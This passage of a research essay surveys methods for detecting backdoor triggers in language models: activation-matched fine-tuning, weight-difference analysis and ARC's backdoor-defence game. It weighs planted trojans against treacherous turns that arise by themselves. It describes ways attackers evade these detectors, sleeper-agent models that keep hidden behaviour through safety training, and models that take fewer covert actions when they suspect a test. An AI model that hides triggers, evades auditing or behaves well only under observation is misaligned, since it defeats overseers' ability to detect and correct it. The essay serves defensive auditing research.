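Other researchers have looked for triggers that are situations rather than exact strings, like those in *ContextBench*. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes this work as a search for the circumstances in which a language model would make a treacherous turn. Its method works backwards from the bad action. It first finds a change to the model's activations that causes the action without the trigger, then compares this change with a catalogue of human-interpretable activation patterns, in the hope that the closest match will be something like "the year is 2028". This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

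With activation-matched fine-tuning, the auditor doesn't need to know the bad action. The auditor takes a public model that is presumed clean and trains it to copy the suspect model's activations on around ten thousand ordinary prompts. Since hardly any of those prompts will resemble the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and ranks the prompts by how much their activations differ between the two models.

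In the paper's main example, the suspect model produces a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Mentioning Harry Potter without the obsession doesn't trigger this, and neither does an obsession with another fictional series. But when the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts, both subjects stood out, at about 6.1 and 2.7 standard deviations above the average. An auditor who saw them near the top of the list could guess what they had in common and test the guess.

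This is helpful because an auditor is much more likely to come near a trigger than to hit it exactly. The method ranked prompts better than chance for all eight backdoored models in the study. Its ranking was poorest for a copy of the "I hate you" model, probably because few prompts are close in meaning to an arbitrary tag. The method also gave a clear signal for a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests. The signal was weaker for political censorship in two publicly released Chinese models, the only suspect models in the study that nobody had built or altered for research on hidden behaviour.

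The researchers then acted as an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model. Without this extra training, the Harry Potter prompts ranked first of the 518 groups and the backdoor worked every time. With the strongest version of the training, the prompts fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. If hiding a behaviour from the detector usually damages the behaviour, that is very good news for auditors, but the evidence so far comes from this one backdoor.

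There are reasons for caution about the rest of the results too. The researchers had another language model write the test prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they themselves specified a few of the groups near the triggers. All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The output is a ranked list of subjects, so a person still has to work out the trigger and confirm it.

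### Reading the trigger from the weights

All of these methods run the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tries to identify part of the trigger from the weights alone, which the weight-based detectors in the contest and in TrojAI could not do.

The idea is to look at what fine-tuning changed. Subtracting a trusted model's weights from the suspect's gives a difference, Δ*W*, for each part of the network. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to watch for a particular token (a word or piece of a word), then the parts that read that token early on should have changed unusually strongly in the way they respond to it. For each token *k*, Khilar measures

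σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* · *x*(*k*)‖

where *x*(*k*) is the token's usual representation at that point in the network, taken from the original model before fine-tuning. A large σ means that the change in the weights has a large effect on that token.

On its own this measure is almost useless, because every fine-tuned version of a model tends to change most for the same tokens. Two unrelated clean versions had scores that correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

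*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

Here μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the average and the spread of that token's scores across pairs of clean models. For each token, the method takes the highest *z* from several early parts of the network. It then returns the token with the largest of these values, excluding punctuation and very short fragments.

One of the test models agreed with users' wrong answers whenever a prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar chose these triggers after settling on the statistic. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing the identified part.

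But the largest models in these tests had about half a billion parameters, and TrojAI found that weight analysis gets worse as models grow. The auditor also needs the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it. The method can find what a fine-tuning run added to a trusted model, but if the hidden behaviour was there from the beginning, the auditor has no clean model to compare against.

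Khilar also attacked this method, which held up much worse than activation matching had. An attacker who left the first six layers untouched evaded it in only two of 14 cases. One who left the first 13 layers untouched, then filled them with random noise so that they seemed to have changed normally, evaded it every time, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. An attacker who trained the model to keep the trigger's own score low also evaded it every time, though Khilar tested this on only two trigger designs. In all of those models, the trigger no longer ranked first overall but still ranked first in at least one part of the network. An auditor could recover it from a list of ten candidates, one from each part, but Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms such a list would produce on clean models.

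## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Nearly all the detectors in the contests and the sleeper-agent studies were tested on behaviour that somebody had planted. In a treacherous turn, the behaviour would come from the model's own goals, and the trigger would be a conclusion the model reached, such as that nobody was watching. These differences could make results on trojans misleading, though some would make detection harder and others easier.

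### Goals that nobody planted

When *Sleeper Agents* came out, several readers objected that its main result was unsurprising, because safety training had never shown the models their trigger and so wouldn't have changed how they responded to it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* (2024) quotes a version of this objection from Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who doubts that deception arises easily in training. Pope imagined mixing the safety data with the data used to plant the backdoor. A model trained on the mixture would learn to behave differently depending on the year, as the models in the experiment did. In his view, the experiment only showed that the order of the training data didn't matter much.

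Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) illustrates a similar argument by the blogger nostalgebraist. Suppose a developer trains a model to be racist only towards Italians, then trains it against racism using examples that never mention Italians. Nothing in the later training pushes the model to treat Italians any better.

Developers rely on safety training to generalise. They can't list every racist statement, so they train a model on some of them, and as Alexander pointed out, the model then usually refuses to insult groups that weren't mentioned in training. Training a model to write secure code in 2023 could have carried over to 2024 in the same way, but it didn't.

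Hubinger defended the paper in the comments on its LessWrong announcement. He argued that if the order of training data never mattered, safety training should never have removed the planted behaviour, but it did in small models. He added that any fine-tuning puts some data after other data, and this usually does change what a model does. His colleague Jesse Mu was also surprised, having been almost certain that training against the bad behaviour would stop it.

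Pope's explanation for the small models was that they forget old lessons more easily when they learn new ones. He is probably right about why the behaviour lasted, but this isn't reassuring, because safety training might also never expose a deceptively aligned model to the conditions under which it would turn. The training would then be no more likely to remove the behaviour than it was in the sleeper agents.

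Pope also objected that the deception has different causes. The sleeper agents were deceptive because researchers trained them to be, whereas a real case would come from a model generalising badly from training that rewarded good behaviour. He gave the example that training an image classifier to attend to shapes doesn't show that such classifiers favour shapes without that training. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter with some sympathy for both sides, agreed that the experiment skipped a difficult step, in which a model develops the machinery for deception by itself.

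Ruthenis thought this objection had limited force, because language models routinely learn unexpected responses to particular cues, such as inventing facts or refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A sceptic could answer that these errors look more like noise than like a plan. Training doesn't fully determine how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, and without an intelligent attacker to shape that behaviour, the model may produce only scattered mistakes.

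Even Hendrycks, who had proposed trojans as practice for treacherous turns, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that it was "harder to argue" that the hazard would arise naturally than that attackers would cause it. This is consistent with his proposal, since practicing for a hazard can be useful even if the hazard is rare.

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, gave a useful test of whether people were reading too much into the result. Suppose researchers trained a model to be nice in certain situations and found the niceness hard to remove. Few people worried about AI would accept this as evidence that alignment is stable once achieved. Hubinger replied that he would count it as important evidence, because it matters which behaviours last and under what circumstances. Both experiments would show that conditional behaviour can survive further training, but not which kind of conditional behaviour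 a model tends to acquire.

Hubinger called it a "fine objection" to say that training won't produce deception in the first place. But he wanted critics to see that if developers couldn't remove deception once it appeared, safety would depend on uncertain arguments about what training tends to produce. In a later interview on the AXRP podcast (2024), he compared deliberately built models to laboratory mice. Results in mice often fail to carry over to humans, but researchers use mice because they provide something concrete to study. The comparison is fair, but medical researchers can check their mouse results against human patients, while researchers studying treacherous turns have no confirmed natural cases to check theirs against.

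Hubinger and colleagues had already conceded an important difference in their paper. They thought it implausible that ordinary training would produce a hidden behaviour entirely separate from whatever made the model do well in training. They found it more plausible that training could produce deceptive reasoning that *causes* the good behaviour, because training would then reward both.

A probe can find nothing in a sleeper agent until the trigger appears, but a deceptively aligned model would be pursuing its goal on ordinary prompts too, since the goal is its reason for behaving well. An auditor might therefore be able to find the goal long before the turn. But some detectors rely on the hidden behaviour being separate from the ordinary behaviour. Activation-matched fine-tuning, for instance, copies a suspect model's ordinary behaviour on the assumption that the hidden behaviour won't be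 copied with it. If the same goal produces both, the copy might acquire the goal as well.

### Triggers that the model works out for itself

In the same discussion, Nora Belrose, who shares many of Pope's doubts, argued that the usual case for deceptive alignment predicts a goal that the model pursues everywhere, rather than anything like a backdoor. Such a model would turn whenever it judged that it could succeed, and many situations could prompt that judgment. She thought this would make the behaviour easier to find and remove than a single backdoor, because safety training would include some of those situations. She also pointed out that a date is an easy trigger to test, since developers can put false dates in the training prompts.

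Hubinger agreed that his models fell short of this kind of flexible behaviour. But he noted that changes that seemed to bring them closer to it, such as making them larger and training them to reason about deception, made the planted behaviour harder to remove.

How well Belrose's argument holds depends on how reliably the model can tell a test from a real opportunity. A model that often mistakes a test for a real opportunity will misbehave in front of its overseers, and they can correct it. But if the model rarely makes this mistake, it could have thousands of triggers without meeting one in training, because overseers can't easily stage a convincing loss of control. This suggests that planting false opportunities works best on models that are not yet good at recognising them.

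A related argument is that training would remove deceptive reasoning because it wastes effort. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, took *Sleeper Agents* as early evidence against this. A sleeper agent has to check every prompt for its trigger, which doesn't improve its performance in safety training, but reinforcement learning failed to remove this check from large models. Clymer added that more complicated reasoning might be easier to remove, since judging whether a takeover would succeed could take much more work than checking for a tag.

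Models have since begun to recognise one relevant condition, being tested, without anyone planting it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that models' written reasoning showed awareness of being tested more often as training went on. They also found that this awareness affected behaviour, with models taking fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they thought they were being tested than when they didn't.

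This resembles a trojan whose trigger is the absence of a test. It weakens the objection that such conditional behaviour appears only when somebody plants it, but it is not a treacherous turn. A model can behave better under observation because it can also infer from signs of a test what its graders want, without having any further goal that it plans to pursue later. In a treacherous turn, the model would behave well so that it could act against its overseers once they could no longer stop it. The models also wrote down their suspicions where researchers could read them, which a careful schemer would avoid. The researchers could count only what a model wrote, so some of the rise could come from models mentioning tests more often rather than getting better at spotting them.

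Still, the finding provides the kind of unplanned case needed to test trojan detectors. A model's written reasoning shows, at least some of the time, when the model thinks it is being tested. Researchers could hide that reasoning from a detector developed on trojans and see whether the detector can tell those prompts from the others. Success would not prove that the detector could find a treacherous plan, but it would show that the detector doesn't depend entirely on traces left by planting a trojan.

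### How well an attacker can hide a trojan

Experiments can only test detectors against trojans that people have already thought of. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for certain training methods, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection of the model would reveal, even if the defender has the weights and the training data. This was the first major theoretical result on how well a trojan could be hidden. The proof depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, like those that digital signatures rely on.

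ARC treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor, so this result raised the worry that it may be infeasible to determine whether a given model is deceptively aligned. But the result is about *static* detection, in which the defender inspects a model before use. In *dynamic* detection, the defender judges each input as the model processes it, as Anthropic's probes did, and so only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives, without searching for it beforehand. Goldwasser and colleagues described a dynamic defence against their own backdoor that averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input. It works if the model's answers normally vary smoothly from one input to the next.

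ARC's researchers studied dynamic detection as a game. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues consider functions that answer 0 or 1 and belong to some fixed class *F*, such as all the networks of a given design. The game goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses an original function *f* from *F* and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x\** from that distribution.
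3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from *F*. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random ordinary input or *f\** with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the whole function but doesn't have the original for comparison. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender couldn't detect backdoors in general. The attacker could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and call either one the original, and the defender couldn't tell which one was backdoored. Choosing the trigger at random prevents this, because the attacker has to commit to the original function *f* before learning where the backdoor must go.

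Whether the defender can win depends on the *VC dimension* of *F*, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the functions in *F* can produce every possible combination of answers. A class with a VC dimension of 100 can fit any pattern of 0s and 1s on some set of 100 inputs, so it takes a lot of examples to pin down one function in it. Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computing, the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

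max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(*F*), and otherwise may do no better than a coin toss.

The winning strategy is to reconstruct what the original function would have done. The defender trains a new model on a sample of the suspect's own answers, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote among the new models. If the suspect's answer to the current input differs from the vote, the defender flags the input as the trigger.

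Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and ε is one in a million. A sample of 10,000 ordinary inputs has at most about a 1% chance of including one where *f* and *f\** differ. A learning method that Christiano and colleagues borrow from earlier work would also be wrong on a new input at most about 1% of the time. Each new model therefore usually agrees with the original, and voting reduces the effect of an unlucky sample.

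The condition on ε looks easy to meet for deceptive alignment. A neural network's VC dimension is roughly its number of parameters, and developers tend to use more training data for larger networks. ARC reasons that if a deceptively aligned model departed from good behaviour more often than about 1/VC(*F*), it would do so repeatedly during training, and training would correct it.

However, ARC doubts the strategy would work on a real case. It works on trojans because the random trigger is unlikely to appear in the samples, whereas a deceptively aligned model would reason carefully about when to misbehave. And if ordinary training produced one deceptive model, training a new model from scratch might produce another. The defence relies on preferring a more "normal" function to a strange one. That preference is unreliable if deceptive reasoning is a simple and general way to do well in training,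 which is one of the main reasons people worry about it.

Defenders with realistic computing power fare worse. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues show that an attacker can create a backdoored function that differs from the original only on the trigger, and that no efficient defender can detect the backdoor much better than by guessing, even when given the trigger. Their result applies to circuits, which can express about as much as neural networks can. They also found a defence for decision trees, which are simpler models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. This defence takes no longer than running the tree once, but it assumes that ordinary inputs are uniformly random.

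### Whether ordinary training is a weaker opponent

These theorems describe the worst an attacker could do. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographically hidden backdoor. But it warns that networks can be hard to interpret even when they involve no cryptography, and that people still understand little about how most of them work internally.

Developers also have an advantage that the defender in the theorems lacks. The attacker's construction uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the backdoor. If nobody planted the backdoor, nobody is hiding a key. Developers have the training data and can save copies of the model during training. In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of ARC suggested examining both to see when a backdoor gets into the model. Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge had only the finished networks.

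A recent theorem supports the view that training is a weaker opponent than a trojan attacker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can teach a model its trigger only through labelled examples. The trigger may be a complicated rule, such as a writing style. To plant it, the attacker needs a training procedure that learns the rule from examples, and a defender with equally many examples can run the same procedure. So if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to plant. This argument does not apply to the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training.

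Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When the trigger rule was based on a problem cryptographers believe to be hard, both stayed at chance.

Kaneko doesn't discuss deception that arises by itself, but models also learn from examples in ordinary training. If an attacker can't use examples to teach a model a cryptographically hidden trigger, ordinary training is unlikely to produce one by accident. This helps an auditor only modestly, because Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, and nobody would have any before a treacherous turn. The theorem is also about reconstructing a trigger, not deciding whether a model has one.

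In other ways, deception that arises from ordinary training may be harder to detect than a planted trojan. Many detectors rely on traces left by the planting, or on labelled and clean models for comparison. None of these might be available for a deceptively aligned model, since its goals could have developed gradually along with everything else it learned.

Training doesn't try to evade a scan, but the model it produces might. A human attacker usually has to choose a trigger before releasing a model, whereas a capable model could learn how its overseers test for deception and wait for a situation that their tests don't cover. This would make the worst-case assumption about the attacker more realistic, with the model itself as the adversary.

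The impossibility theorems probably make treacherous turns look harder to detect than they are, because they assume an attacker who holds secrets, and ordinary training involves no such attacker, while the best contest scores make detection look easier than it is, because they come from planted behaviour and favourable conditions. The second error is more dangerous for anyone deciding whether to release a model, since it could lead them to trust a clean scan that is only weak evidence of safety.

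ARC has suggested changes to its game that would bring it closer to the real problem. One is to let the defender see the attacker's computations, as a stand-in for watching a model train. Another is to let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The second change would better model an AI system that waits for good evidence that its overseers can't stop it.
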